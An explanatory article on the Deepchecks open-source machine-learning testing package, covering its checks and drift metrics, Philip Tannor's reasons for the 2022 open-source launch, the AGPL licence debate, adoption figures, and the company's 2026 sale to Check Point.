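# Philip Tannor and the open-source launch of Deepchecks

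## What does the Deepchecks package test, and how?

Deepchecks is a Python package that tests machine-learning models, and the data behind them, for faults. The Israeli company of the same name dates from 2019, according to CTech's *Check Point acquires Israeli AI startup Deepchecks’ team and technology* (2026). Philip Tannor, the chief executive, and Shir Chorev, the chief technology officer, founded the company. Tannor is a data scientist. His company profile, Deepchecks' *Philip Tannor*, lists the Talpiot programme, an elite technology track of the Israeli military, and a master's degree from Tel Aviv University with a thesis in machine learning. The company released the package as open source on 6 January 2022 under the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL), which requires anyone who offers a modified version of the software over a network to share its source code.

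The package began as a tool for validation, which means testing a model and its data for faults, before or after the model goes into use. Monitoring is narrower and means watching a model's inputs and outputs once it is in use. In a 2023 Deepchecks press release, Tannor argued that machine-learning teams were deploying and monitoring software without first testing it systematically, which he said made little sense.

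### Why a good test score can mislead

Suppose a bank wants a model that predicts which loan applicants will fail to repay. It has tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns, on 10,000 past loans. Each row is one loan. Each column (a "feature") holds one fact about the loan, such as income or region, except for the final column, the label, which records whether the borrower repaid. Analysts train the model on 8,000 rows, the training set, and hold back the other 2,000 as a test set. They then run the model on the test set and count how often its predictions match the labels.

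Now suppose one column records how many reminder letters the bank sent each borrower. Borrowers who stop paying get letters, so the column nearly reveals who stopped paying, and the model scores very well. But new applicants have received no letters, so the column is always zero when the bank must decide, and the model is close to useless. This is called data leakage, which occurs when the training data includes information that would not be available in real use and so inflates measured performance. The test set cannot expose the problem because the analysts took that set from the same table.

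Dropping the column fixes the leak, but the model may still fail a year later. The bank might open branches in a new region, or a change to its web form might turn monthly incomes into yearly ones. Either change would produce drift, a difference in distribution between two datasets, in this case the old loans and the new applications. An early Deepchecks documentation page, *Train Test Feature Drift*, gives the example of a replacement sensor that reports centimetres where the old one reported inches.

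Deepchecks' later *Drift User Guide* distinguishes data drift from concept drift with the example of a model that predicts income from education. If a government programme puts many more people through university, the data changes, but the link between degrees and pay can stay the same. If employers start to value experience over degrees, the link itself changes, which is concept drift. Deepchecks advises that concept drift almost always requires changing the model, usually by retraining it on newer data.

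### Inputs, checks, conditions and suites

The fullest account of the design is *Deepchecks*, a short paper by Chorev, Tannor and colleagues (2022) in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. A user can supply up to four things: the raw data, the processed training data with its labels, test data that the model has not seen, and the model itself. Few tasks need all four; checking a newly received table for broken columns, for example, requires no model.

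The model needs only a "predict" method, which takes rows and returns predictions, and, for classification (sorting rows into classes, such as "repays" and "defaults"), a method that returns the probability of each class. Both must follow the conventions of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. Models from XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, three popular libraries for tabular data, already do. Some checks also require figures for how heavily the model relies on each feature. If the model doesn't provide them, the package estimates them by permutation, shuffling the values of one feature at a time and measuring how much worse the predictions get.

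A check tests one aspect of the data or model. It produces a display, such as a graph or table, and a return value that code can use. On its own, a check doesn't determine whether the result is acceptable. For example, a check for duplicate rows reports the share of duplicates, and the user decides whether 7% is too many.

A condition encodes that judgement as a rule attached to a check. The rule turns the check's value into pass, fail or warning and returns a short statement of the result. Teams can set their own thresholds and write their own checks.

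A suite is an ordered set of checks, with or without conditions, that the user runs with one call and reads as one report. The example in the project's README takes four lines of code, which import a suite, create it, run it on the two datasets and the model, and save the report as a web page. A team can also run a suite automatically whenever somebody changes the model, much as software engineers rerun tests after every code change.

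Chorev and colleagues describe three ready-made suites, which follow the order of a project. The first checks new data, before any modelling, for duplicates, malformed text, outliers and inconsistent labels. The second runs after the analysts split the data and before they train a model. It tests whether the training and test sets resemble each other and checks for data leakage. The third compares a trained model's performance with several benchmarks and searches for segments of the data where the model does badly. In the bank's case, that might be self-employed applicants under 30, a group small enough that errors on it would barely affect overall accuracy.

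### The five groups of checks

At the time of the paper the package held more than 39 checks, in five groups.

The distribution group checks whether training and test data differ. It includes drift tests for each feature and for the label, and a comparison of "trust scores", which estimate how much to rely on a model's individual predictions.

Integrity checks examine only the data. One looks for duplicate rows, and another looks for rare data types within a column, such as a few text entries among thousands of numbers. These often appear because someone typed a word like "unknown" into a numeric field such as income. A third check finds columns with the same value in every row, which a model can't learn anything from.

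The methodology group covers mistakes in how the analysts built the model, and would catch the bank's problem with reminder letters. One check calculates a Predictive Power Score for each feature, which measures how well that column alone predicts the label. A column that predicts repayment almost perfectly is a reason to suspect leakage. Another check looks for test rows that also appear in the training data, since a model can get those right by memorizing them. A third tests whether too many training rounds have made a gradient-boosted model, which adds small decision trees one after another, fit the noise in its training data (overfitting).

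Evaluation checks measure performance. One compares the model with a much simpler one, such as a single decision tree. If the bank's complex model barely beats the tree, the added complexity has done little to improve accuracy. Another tests calibration, which means that about 20% of the applicants given a 20% chance of default should default. The overview group only lists the type and role of each column and the model's settings.

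The company later changed these groups. It restructured the tabular checks in version 0.7.0, and its later documentation lists feature drift under "train test validation", which is closer to how the suites are organized.

### A drift score worked by hand

In the original design the package scored drift in categorical features (those with a fixed list of values, such as region) with the population stability index, or PSI. For each category, let p be its share of the training data and q its share of the test data. Then:

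PSI = sum over categories of (p − q) × ln(p/q)

The two factors always have the same sign, so every category that has shifted increases the total. Identical distributions score zero.

The company's documentation uses a made-up column of fruit names, with training shares of 50% apple, 30% orange and 20% banana. Suppose the test shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The terms are:

- apple: (0.5 − 0.4) × ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.1 × 0.223 = 0.022
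- orange: (0.3 − 0.3) × ln(0.3/0.3) = 0
- banana: (0.2 − 0.3) × ln(0.2/0.3) = −0.1 × −0.405 = 0.041

The PSI is about 0.063. The shares of apples and bananas each changed by ten points, but bananas contribute nearly twice as much to the PSI because ten points is a larger change relative to their smaller share. The documentation's example condition allows a PSI of up to 0.2, so this column would pass.

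The documentation's own test data has 50% apples, 25% oranges, 15% bananas and 10% lemons, a fruit absent from the training data. The formula cannot be applied literally here because the logarithm of zero is not finite, yet the published score is 0.22. Replacing the zero with 1% gives about 0.23, so the software evidently applies a floor of roughly that size. With that floor, nearly all of the score comes from the lemons, and the column fails the condition.

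For numerical features, the early versions compared distributions using the Earth Mover's Distance. If one distribution is pictured as a heap of soil, this is the least work needed to reshape it into the other, where work is the amount of soil moved times the distance it moves.

Later versions changed both defaults. Deepchecks' *TrainTestFeatureDrift*, the documentation for version 0.6, still lists the original pair. Deepchecks' *Releases*, the change log, lists a measure called Cramér's V as added in version 0.7.0, and by version 0.8 Deepchecks had made it the default for categories. The numerical default changed to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic ("KS") in version 0.12.0, around the start of 2023, according to the copy of the change log in Safety's *Deepchecks*, an entry in a security firm's package database. Deepchecks' *FeatureDrift*, a reference page, lists both older measures as options.

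The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 60% of past applicants earned less than a certain sum and only 45% of new ones do, the gap at that sum is 0.15. Cramér's V starts from the chi-squared test, which compares the counts in each category with those expected if both datasets had the same shares. For two datasets, chi-squared is divided by the total number of rows, and V is the square root of the result. With 1,000 rows in each set, the 50/30/20 and 40/30/30 split above gives a V of about 0.12.

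Deepchecks says it prefers V because PSI has no upper limit and is hard to explain, whereas V always lies between 0 and 1. It adds that PSI may work better for variables that have categories with fewer than about five samples.

The company ran the same made-up data through both generations of the check. The later results are in Deepchecks' *Feature Drift*.

| Column | Early default | Later default |
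|---|---|---|
| Numerical, unchanged | 0.012 (Earth Mover's Distance) | 0.055 (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) |
| Numerical, shifted | 0.251 (Earth Mover's Distance) | 0.699 (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) |
| Fruit, unchanged | 0.004 (PSI) | 0.005 (Cramér's V) |
| Fruit, with lemons | 0.223 (PSI) | 0.229 (Cramér's V) |

Both versions identify the two altered columns, but their scores are on quite different scales, and the example condition kept its old limit of 0.1. Under the new measure, chance variation alone gives an unchanged column a score of more than half that limit. A team that upgraded without specifying a measure could have seen conditions change from pass to fail on identical data.

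Each of these scores measures one column at a time, so they miss changes in how columns relate. For example, high earners might once have been older applicants and now be younger ones, while the spread of ages and of incomes stays the same. The package has a separate check for such changes, which trains a second model to tell training rows from test rows. The better the model can tell them apart, the more the datasets differ.

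### What a failed condition means

Chorev and colleagues give the example of a condition that fails when more than 5% of the training rows are duplicates. A fault in the data pipeline could cause that, such as a job that loaded the same file twice. But if only 2% of the bank's past borrowers defaulted, its analysts might deliberately copy those rows several times so that the model gives them more weight, a standard technique called oversampling. In a dataset with few columns, many ordinary customers may also have identical rows. The condition fails in all of these cases, so the analysts have to investigate whether there is a fault.

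In the fruit example, the lemon column fails its drift condition even though drift could not have reduced the model's accuracy. The labels are random, so the model had nothing to learn. It also gave the fruit columns an importance of zero.

Later versions offer a partial remedy, a combined score that weights each feature's drift by its importance to the model. In the made-up data, the two numerical columns have importances of 0.69 and 0.31, and a plain weighted average of their drift scores is 0.25. The default method cubes the scores before weighting them, then takes the cube root of the sum. This gives about 0.47, because cubing increases the influence of the one badly shifted column. Neither figure measures lost accuracy, but Deepchecks presents the combined score as a sign of possible deterioration when the true labels are not yet known.

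A check can also pass despite a change that matters to the business. Deepchecks' drift guide gives the example of card transactions in which the share of fraud doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%. Cramér's V is only about 0.02, far below any threshold mentioned so far, so the default settings miss the change. An option that gives every class equal weight fixes this, but users have to know to switch it on.

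### Tables first, then images and text

The January 2022 release handled tabular data only. Deepchecks's early documentation listed computer vision, meaning models that work on images, as an upcoming release. Deepchecks added a basic vision package in the pre-releases of version 0.5 and labelled it alpha during the development of 0.6. By March 2022, when the paper first appeared, image support was in beta. In August, replying to comments under Chorev's *Deepchecks Testing Package*, a listing on the product-launch site Product Hunt, Tannor said that tabular data was fully supported, vision was in beta, and text was "coming soon". Deepchecks still labelled vision as beta in the documentation for version 0.17.

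Images needed a different approach to drift because the value of a single pixel is almost meaningless on its own. The package calculates properties of each image, such as brightness, and compares their distributions. The results need to be interpreted as carefully as any other drift score. In the company's own example, a set of food photographs gets brighter because people are eating more eggs.

Deepchecks added support for text last, as an alpha release in version 0.13 in 2023. It initially covered two tasks, classifying whole texts and labelling the individual words or word fragments within them. Deepchecks moved it to beta in version 0.14.1. Text checks measure drift in two ways, and the company recommends using both. One compares simple properties of the texts, which are easy to explain but lose information. The other compares embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces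 to represent meaning. These can reveal subtler changes but make it hard to say what has changed.

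## Why did Tannor make the package open source?

Deepchecks first had a closed product, and it created the free package partly because that product was hard to sell. Tannor (2022) told the story in *900 Stars in 2 Weeks*, a blog post published about three weeks after the release. The post is partly an advertisement, and in it Tannor asks readers to suggest candidates for a job, but he is frank about the company's commercial motives.

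### From paid monitoring to a free package

For about 18 months the company put most of its developers on a monitoring system for large companies that already had models in use. Heads of AI at such companies told Tannor that monitoring was their main problem, and they were willing to pay for a solution. But sales were slow. Before a trial could begin, someone at the customer's company usually had to secure a provisional budget and get approval from the IT and security departments, though nobody there had yet seen the product do anything useful.

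Around January 2021, the company's algorithms team began a side project for validation. A user would upload a model and data to a website and download a PDF report. The team interviewed four or five data scientists, who liked the idea but asked whether they could add their own checks, whether they had to send their data to Deepchecks' server, and whether they could have a Python package instead. The company concluded that the project needed a lot of work and was too separate from monitoring for one team to do both, so it shelved the pilot.

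Chorev described a warmer reception in a launch note on Product Hunt. She wrote that the first people to see the prototype, which the company named the "Preemptive report", asked why nothing like it existed yet. She added that open source was clearly the right choice for a tool that developers would use during research. Tannor's account suggests more hesitation, since the pilot went unused for about eight months.

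In September 2021 the team found a way to use the same infrastructure for both products. The checks would go into an open-source Python package, and customers of the monitoring system would set up their dashboards and alerts with suites from that package. Work on the free tool would also improve the paid one, which removed the main objection to the pilot.

After a week of preparation, the whole company tried the idea in a three-day hackathon in October and finished with a working demo called "mlchecks". Early feedback was good. The company then committed more than 80% of its resources to the open package for the next few months and decided to publish much of its existing code. It set the release for 6 January 2022, about three months away. Tannor calls the date fairly arbitrary, but six weeks seemed too short and he didn't want to launch too close to the holidays.

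### Why test before deployment?

The package also reflected a view that Chorev explained in a 2022 podcast interview, Haimovitch's *Deepchecks's Shir Chorev*. Deepchecks had seen many customers' machine-learning models in use, and she believed the teams could have found many of the problems much earlier, during research or just before deployment.

When Tannor complained about untested models in 2023, including in SiliconANGLE's *Deepchecks raises $14M to validate machine learning models continuously* (2023), he compared them with ordinary software, which teams would never deploy without systematic testing. By this standard, Deepchecks itself should have started with testing, but it had started with monitoring.

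Chorev accepts the comparison but points to two ways models are harder to test. Programmers can measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that their tests have run. Full coverage shows that the tests reached every part of the program, though not that the program is correct. Models have no clear equivalent, because their possible inputs are practically endless and it isn't obvious what it would mean to "cover" the numbers inside a neural network.

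Models also tend to fail silently. A program given the wrong kind of input will often crash or show an error, but a model given the wrong numbers still returns a result. Chorev gives the example of a feature that ran from 0 to 1 in the training data but runs from 0 to 100 in live use. A lender might not learn for months that the loans it approved were going badly, because it takes that long to find out who repays.

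She once nearly deployed such a failure herself. After cutting a project from about 50 features to two, she switched to a different software framework, which changed the order of the rows. The labels no longer matched the data, so the model had trained on effectively random answers. She noticed only because she measured its performance again just before deployment, and finding the cause took her about a day. Comparing the model with a very simple one should expose this kind of fault. She told Haimovitch that accuracy can fall from 0.90 to 0.85 for ordinary reasons, but performing worse than a naive model is a good sign that something is wrong.

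A software team usually has a specification that defines the right output, but a machine-learning team often doesn't know exactly what its model should have learned, or whether the data is good enough to learn it from. No package can supply that knowledge. Chorev answers that the same kinds of fault recur across projects, even if each team has to decide what counts as a fault in its own field. This is also why it makes sense to share the tests. One bank's tests for its payment software would be of little use to a hospital, but both could use the same check for duplicate rows.

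Without such a package, she said, the most senior member of a team would probably review each model by hand before deployment. In 2023 she told VentureBeat that validating models takes expensive experts, whereas quality assurance for ordinary software is often an entry-level job. This made automation easier to sell to employers, as well as useful to their staff.

### Public benefit and commercial interest

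Tannor gave several reasons for making the package open source, which differ in how much they concern benefits to users and to the company.

He wrote that the package had to be open source so that organizations could use it on their own premises with sensitive data. A hospital, for example, may be unable to send patient records to an outside server. This is a reason to run software locally, which closed programs can also do. But open code lets the hospital's security staff inspect what they are installing, and they can download it for free instead of having to buy it.

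Tannor also wanted users to contribute checks. Chorev said users' requests led to some of the package's best checks, including the one that finds columns with a single value. Everyone who installs the package gets the new checks, and the company learns what its potential customers need.

Tannor also wanted to reach more people. He thought validation could serve a much larger group than monitoring could, including students and data scientists whose models were not yet in use. Few of them would ever buy an enterprise product. But he and Chorev had always wanted to build a "household name" among data scientists, which would have been hard to do through a few slow corporate sales.

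He also hoped the package would give the field a common language and a standard protocol for testing. Practitioners mostly wrote their own tests, which took a lot of work and required senior staff, and vendors kept most of the commercial alternatives secret until a buyer spoke to them. A shared standard would make it easier for one team to read another's results. Tannor wanted his own package to be that standard, and "Deepchecks" to become a synonym for testing machine learning, and even a verb.

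The last reason was openly commercial. Tannor expected people who valued the free package to prefer Deepchecks to a less community-minded rival for an enterprise deal. He cited no such deal, but he was writing only three weeks after the release. Under a picture of a sloth, he joked that this is how a trial feels "when you can't arm your DS champion with ammunition" ("DS" means data science). With a free package, a data scientist could show a manager useful results before anyone had to ask for a budget.

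Users benefit because they can use the package without ever paying, but commercial considerations better explain the timing. Data scientists had asked in early 2021 for a local package they could extend, but the company shelved the project. The company went ahead once the same work could also support the product it sold.

In an August 2022 comment under Chorev's listing, Tannor said the company could give practitioners the package while it focused its "commercial efforts elsewhere", for example where people other than machine-learning practitioners were involved. Monitoring was the paid product then, but the company open-sourced much of it in June 2023. Chorev explained in *Deepchecks Monitoring* that the company had planned to keep monitoring closed and aim it at companies already using the testing package, but had found a wider need for an open version.

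The free edition monitored one model per deployment. Customers paid for advanced security, larger-scale deployment, a central dashboard and templates for audits. This fits Tannor's remark, since managers and auditors are likely to care about such features more than data scientists do. Chorev presented the free edition as a way for teams of any size to get state-of-the-art monitoring, but in the code's README, Deepchecks (2023) called the one-line installation a "hobby instance" and warned that it would not scale to real-time production use. A company with several busy models would probably have needed the paid edition.

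### Preparing the release

After setting a date, the company also had to decide whether the package was ready. It asked every tester whether they would use the package if they had come across it without knowing the company, and whether they would recommend it to a friend. Most testers had to answer yes to both.

About a month before the launch, the company began what Tannor calls a "silent release". Testers received a link to the real code repository, so that their experience would be close to that of a user after launch, and a request not to pass it on. The testing then ran to three deadlines:

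- 30 days before release (7 December 2021): a few friends and relatives
- 20 days before (17 December): a couple of teams
- 10 days before (27 December): dozens of users

Each round prepared the package for the next, larger one. The team kept the days after the last round free for fixing bugs and was ready to consider a delay if testers still weren't satisfied. According to Tannor, the team met every deadline and released the package on the planned date.

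Friends tend to be polite, and the first question was sensibly worded to correct for that. Tannor gives no tally of the answers, and Chorev told Haimovitch only that they were "usually yes".

Tannor's main lesson was how much documentation matters. The company had planned to launch with only a README, until testers made clear that they needed at least basic documentation. Improving the README and documentation then did more for users' experience than changing the code did. The day before the release, Tannor noticed that several major documentation changes were still missing, but he said nothing because he thought it was too late. Chorev overslept the next morning because she had been up all night making those changes.

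He also concluded that the package should help new users as quickly as possible, because people recommend tools that help them right away. By the launch, users could benefit from it by adding a few lines of code to an existing notebook. Customers in the monitoring trials, by contrast, had needed internal approval before they saw any benefit.

Tannor thought that working in public raised the team's standards because critical strangers could read the code. He was less satisfied with the company's tone. Deepchecks was still learning how to talk to a community after years as what he called a "classic sales" company, and he worried that its messages might sound too much like sales pitches.

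### The argument over the licence

The company limited what it gave away by choosing the AGPL licence. Under Chorev's listing, a user named Meir Maor, who had evaluated the package shortly after its launch, praised it but advised others to check whether the AGPL allowed them to use the free version or they needed a commercial agreement.

Tannor replied that the company wanted practitioners to be able to use the package freely on their own models, but also wanted to avoid a dispute like the one between Elastic and Amazon. Elastic makes Elasticsearch, a search engine that Amazon began offering as a hosted service in 2015. In a January 2021 post titled *Amazon*, Elastic accused Amazon of misusing its trademark and confusing customers about whether the two firms were working together. Elastic changed its licence to stop companies from selling its products as a service without collaborating with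 it.

The AGPL alone would not have stopped a cloud company from doing the same with Deepchecks. The Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007) grants "unlimited permission to run the unmodified Program", so the company could host the package unchanged and charge for access. It would have to share source code only if it modified the package. Deepchecks could then see the improvements, but the company could keep selling the service. The GNU Project's *Why the Affero GPL* explains that the licence is meant to let the original developer benefit from changes that someone else runs on a server. Elastic's complaint about its name was a trademark matter, which the AGPL would not have settled.

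Elastic's later choice gives Tannor some support. In 2024 Elastic added the AGPL as an option alongside its stricter licences and suggested that the AGPL might now be enough for companies like itself. By then, however, Amazon had invested in its own separate version of the software, so Elastic had less to fear.

The AGPL is a stronger obstacle to a company that wants to build Deepchecks into a closed product and distribute it. Anyone who distributes a work based on the package must license the whole work under the AGPL. Few vendors of closed machine-learning platforms would accept that, but they could ask the copyright holder for separate terms. Tannor offered such vendors a "designated license" as part of a business deal, so the AGPL also gave the company something to sell.

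Tannor also claimed that many of the usual worries about the AGPL did not apply, because Deepchecks was not "used in the actual production code".

For most users, the text of the licence supports his claim. Analysts at the bank in the earlier example can run the package, and alter it for their own use, without publishing anything. If they put an altered version on an internal website, they would have to offer its source code to the site's users, who would presumably be the bank's staff. Testing a model with Deepchecks doesn't place the model under the AGPL, and the licence covers a program's output only in the unusual case where the output is itself a covered work.

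Large companies do not always follow the license's text so closely. Google's *AGPL Policy* forbids AGPL code throughout the company, for fear that Google would have to publish the source code of any service, such as Gmail, that came to depend on it. Google describes the ban as "aggressively-broad". Employees may not install AGPL programs on their workstations without explicit authorization, so a data scientist there would need permission to try Deepchecks, even outside production. Yahoo's *The AGPL license* also tells staff to assume that they should not use such code, though the company has approved a few exceptions.

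DeVault (2020), in *The falsehoods of anti-AGPL propaganda*, argues that Google describes obligations that the licence does not impose. Even if that is right, it doesn't help an employee whose company has banned the software. Tannor said he based his view on many interviews with users, but people at companies with a ban may never have become users.

The move into monitoring further weakened his argument. The 2023 monitoring service, also under the AGPL apart from one commercially licensed folder, was designed to run alongside live models. Chorev said teams would mainly send it data through a Python library. A company that ran the service unmodified would still not have to publish anything, but a cautious lawyer would now want to know which licence covered the library, and whether live code that imported the library counted as a work based on it. Tannor's assurance that the package stayed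 out of production code did not settle these questions.

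## How was the package received, and what became of it?

Tannor expected the package to go unnoticed for a few months, but on release day about 250 people starred (bookmarked) it on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. By his count, it had about 100 stars from the silent release before that day, about 350 by the end of the day, and 900 after two weeks. The total in the title of his post, *900 Stars in 2 Weeks*, includes the first 100, so the two weeks themselves brought about 800. Growth then slowed, and the package had 970 stars after a little more than three weeks.

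Over the same three weeks, the package had just over 3,000 downloads, excluding bots and mirror sites, from PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. Tannor thought many people starred the package and sent it to friends, then waited a while before trying it on their own data.

LinkedIn brought the most visitors to the code. Tannor's post there reached almost 70,000 people, and he guessed that one by Rami Krispin, whom he had not known, reached more. Itay Gabbay, one of the company's developers, wrote a Reddit post on release day that also drew many readers. A couple of days later the package appeared on GitHub's list of trending Python projects and stayed there for three days. The list sent visitors to the code, as did a tweet about it, though Tannor's own announcement on Twitter got only seven likes.

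Some of this attention came from the company's own network, and Tannor noticed the same problem in his figures for the documentation site. The United States had the most visitors but Israel had more sessions, and he wondered whether those sessions came from his own developers. Outside that network, Yannic Kilcher covered the package on the video programme *ML News*, and two writers the team had never met reviewed or featured it on the site Towards Data Science.

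### Praise on Product Hunt, complaints on GitHub

On 8 August 2022, seven months after the release, Chorev posted the package on Product Hunt, where members vote on new products. It got 173 upvotes and 96 comments and finished second for the day. Its six reviews there average 5.00 out of 5.

The response to Chorev's listing is weak evidence of the package's quality. Many of the comments are congratulations, some from people who said they were looking forward to trying the package, and many others are the founders' replies. Tannor's brother Daniel wrote that validating models with Deepchecks made him feel "warm and fuzzy inside". Ariel Biller, who moderates r/mlops, a Reddit forum on running machine-learning systems, declared no affiliation with the company and called its open-source work admirable, but did not mention using the package.

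Three commenters reported using the package. Shauli Rozen said it had been very helpful to a team. Ori Kabeli's team had done such tests by hand before recently switching to the package, and Kabeli found its design "delightful to work with". Paula Marañón had used it on a project with tabular data and was now using it on images. None of them estimated how much time it had saved or named a fault it had caught.

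People with a problem are more likely to go to GitHub, where anyone can open an "issue" to report a bug or ask for a feature. In June 2024, Deepchecks' *Issues*, the public list for the package, included a request for faster loading and a report that some check results did not appear in Weights & Biases, a service for recording experiments. Other users wanted support for models that predict several numbers at once, or that predict a number from a text.

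Four of the package's main developers opened 15 of the 23 most recent open issues, evidently to plan their work, so the total number of open issues overstates how much users complained. The delays in handling issues are more serious. Eleven of the 23 were still labeled as needing to be sorted and prioritized, and eight of those had been open for about 11 months or longer.

### What stars and downloads measure

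The number of stars has kept growing since the launch, but more and more slowly. The figures below combine Tannor's count with later ones from Ecosyste.ms, which indexes open-source software; Snyk (2024), a security firm that scores packages; and Enterprise DNA (2026), a software directory that takes its numbers from GitHub. The monthly gains are averages since the previous row.

| Date | Stars | Gain per month | Source |
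|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | about 970 | – | Tannor |
| April 2024 | 3,327 | 89 | Ecosyste.ms |
| December 2024 | 3,651 | 38 | Snyk |
| May 2025 | 3,787 | 31 | Ecosyste.ms |
| August–September 2025 | 3,889 | 26 | Ecosyste.ms |
| July 2026 | 4,017 | 13 | Enterprise DNA |
| November 2026 | 4,069 | 13 | Enterprise DNA |

Adding a star takes one click, and the star stays until the user removes it. The total could keep rising even if everybody stopped using the software, so the monthly gain is a better guide to current interest. In late 2026, that gain was about a seventh of its average over the first two years. Neither number measures how many people ran the package.

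In April 2024 Ecosyste.ms found the package on 22 "awesome lists", which GitHub users compile to recommend software on a subject, but several are copies of one another or simply record what one person has starred. The company also kept copies of four such lists in its GitHub account, two of them last updated within ten days of the launch. Copying a list is the usual first step in proposing a change to it, so the company may have suggested some of the entries itself.

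Downloads are a closer measure of use, but Tannor warned that they are "really hard to measure". An organization with thousands of users might download the package once and share it internally, which counts as one download. Bots and mirror sites push the number up, and PyPI does not count copies that people get by other routes.

Automated testing can also inflate the download count. Suppose a team runs its checks after every code change, each time on a fresh machine that reinstalls the package. At 50 runs a day, that team would generate 1,100 downloads in a month of 22 working days. Ecosyste.ms recorded 37,907 downloads from PyPI in one month around August 2025, which could have come from about 35 such teams or from tens of thousands of people who each installed the package once.

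In June 2023 the company told VentureBeat that its platform had passed 500,000 downloads. That would average about 30,000 a month since the launch, which is plausible given the later figure. But the company did not say whether it had excluded bots and mirrors, as Tannor did in 2022.

The company also said that AWS, Booking and Wix used its software, along with organizations in finance and healthcare. It did not say how any of the three used it, so the software could have been a company-wide standard or a tool used by one data scientist.

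Other people's code also relies on the package, which is a more direct sign of use. Around August 2025, Ecosyste.ms counted 92 code repositories and seven other packages that depended on it, though the count may include duplicates. It also excludes private code, where a bank or hospital would keep its tests. Together, the figures suggest a package with a modest following that was still in regular use more than three years after its release, but not the "household name" that Tannor wanted.

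### The turn to language models

In June 2023 the company announced $14 million in seed funding. Alpha Wave Ventures led the round, and Hetz Ventures and Grove Ventures took part. The company released its monitoring product as open source the same day. Chorev told VentureBeat that being open source had helped the company's tools gain adoption even in large enterprises, which had traditionally bought closed systems.

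Deepchecks seems never to have raised another round. Three years later, Check Point, an Israeli cybersecurity company, agreed to buy its team and technology. CTech, citing PitchBook, reported then that Deepchecks had raised a total of $14 million since 2019.

By then the company had turned to testing applications built on large language models, such as a chatbot that answers a bank's customers. The methods used to test a loan model do not carry over easily, because a loan model's prediction can be checked against a label, while a customer's question may have many acceptable answers and no complete list of them.

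The company built a separate product, Deepchecks LLM Evaluation, which scores properties of a text, such as whether it contains personal information, much as the open-source package already did for simpler text models. Deepchecks' *0.19.0 Release Notes* describe a feature that highlights the words that explain a text's score, and mention improvements to automatic annotation. The product had reached version 0.21.0 by December 2024. Its version numbers are independent of the open-source package's, although both have had a version 0.19.0.

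The open package got less attention as this work went on. In April 2024 a user opened an issue asking whether it would support language models, and by June no one had prioritized the request. Ecosyste.ms counted 1,488 commits (recorded changes to the code) over the project's life, but only 13, made by five people, in a twelve-month period that ended around mid-2025.

Work on the open monitoring product seems to have stopped too. Deepchecks last updated the main code in July 2025, about two years after the release. Earlier that year, the company copied garak, an open-source tool that tests language models for vulnerabilities, to its GitHub account, another small sign of its interest in language models.

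Chorev wrote on Product Hunt in 2022 that the company's commitment was "to keep this project open source" and to continue building tools around it for tabular data, images and text. The package stayed open source, and the company added the text checks in 2023, but the newer evaluation work went into a different product, which the package's README did not list among its open-source components.

### The Check Point deal

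Check Point (2026) announced on 19 May that it had signed a definitive agreement to acquire Deepchecks' team and intellectual property. It was launching a platform on which AI agents manage a customer's network security, for instance by turning a plain-language request into firewall rules, and wanted a way to measure whether those agents behaved well. Ofir Korzenyak, its vice-president for AI technologies, said any system of several agents needed an evaluation layer to continuously measure and improve it, and that the Deepchecks team was strong in this area.

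This is still validation and monitoring as Tannor and Chorev had used the terms. Security Boulevard's *Check Point Acquires Deepchecks as It Builds Out Agentic Security Platform* describes the technology as a way to judge whether agents are reliable before and after deployment. But the software being tested had changed from a loan model to an agent that edits firewall rules. Check Point's announcement described Deepchecks as a platform for evaluating agents and did not mention the open-source package.

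The companies did not disclose the price, but industry sources told CTech they estimated it at $10 million to $20 million. Investors had put $14 million into Deepchecks, so by that estimate Check Point paid at most $6 million more than they had, and possibly less. The purchase was also small for Check Point, whose three earlier Israeli deals that year were worth roughly $150 million combined, according to CTech.

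It is less clear whether the deal has closed. A definitive agreement binds the parties to a sale but does not complete it, and neither company appears to have announced a completion date. Naschitz Brandes Amir (2026), the law firm that advised Check Point, refers to "its acquisition of the team and technology" without saying when it took effect. The company directory entry *Deepchecks · raw details* gives the acquisition date as 19 May, but that is the day the deal was announced.

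Check Point did not mention Deepchecks in its results of 30 July. It called its acquisition-related costs for the quarter "insignificant", but it was discussing cash flow from operations, which would not normally include a purchase price, so the remark does not show whether the deal closed. The deal has probably gone through, given the law firm's wording and the months that have passed, but there is no public confirmation.

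### Who maintains the package now?

The company released the latest version, 0.19.1, on 15 December 2024. PyPI still offered it in May 2026, and Enterprise DNA still listed it as the latest on 13 November. The last commit was then 320 days old, which dates it to 28 December 2025. The package had 257 open issues, and the median wait for a first reply was 110.9 days.

Enterprise DNA gives the project 24 out of 100 on a health score meant to show whether anyone is maintaining it. That score is generous, because the project earned only 19 of the 80 points available, and 15 of those were for belonging to an organization's account instead of an individual's. The other four were for recent activity, out of a possible 30, and it got none for releases or replies. Snyk gave the package 81 out of 100 in December 2024, eleven days after the last release. The two firms use different methods, so the gap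 is not an exact measure of decline.

The long gap between releases matters more to most users than the date of the last commit. Ecosyste.ms recorded new code as late as 27 August 2025, and more followed in December, but anyone who installs the package in the ordinary way gets the code from December 2024. A testing package can break even if nobody edits it, because the libraries it relies on keep changing. In July 2023 one of the developers opened an issue about supporting newer versions of Transformers, a library for language models, and it was still open 11 months later. Outsiders do some upkeep, and Anaconda.org, which also distributes packages, lists builds of version 0.19.1 from October 2025, but these repackage the old version without adding features.

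Neither Deepchecks nor Check Point appears to have said who will maintain the package. The obvious candidates are the people Check Point was hiring. Judging by the names and initials on Ecosyste.ms, eight of the ten people who wrote the company's 2022 paper made about four-fifths of the commits. Outsiders also contributed code, bug reports and documentation, but most made only a few changes.

Other people are free to take over the package, because the AGPL's permissions cannot be withdrawn from users who follow its terms. A sale of the company's intellectual property does not affect their right to use, change and share the existing code. Check Point could release later versions under different terms, at least for code whose copyright it owns, and could sell the separate licences that Tannor once offered to vendors.

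GitHub users had made 302 copies of the repository by November 2026, but people often make a copy just to try something out or propose one small change. PyPI also carries a renamed version, runml-checks. Around August 2025 it had one release, and Ecosyste.ms counted seven downloads in a month.

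## How does Deepchecks compare with other testing tools?

Most alternatives to Deepchecks test something different or run at a different stage. In the bank's project, the table of past loans could arrive damaged, the model's code could contain a bug, or the trained model could fail on applicants unlike those it learned from.

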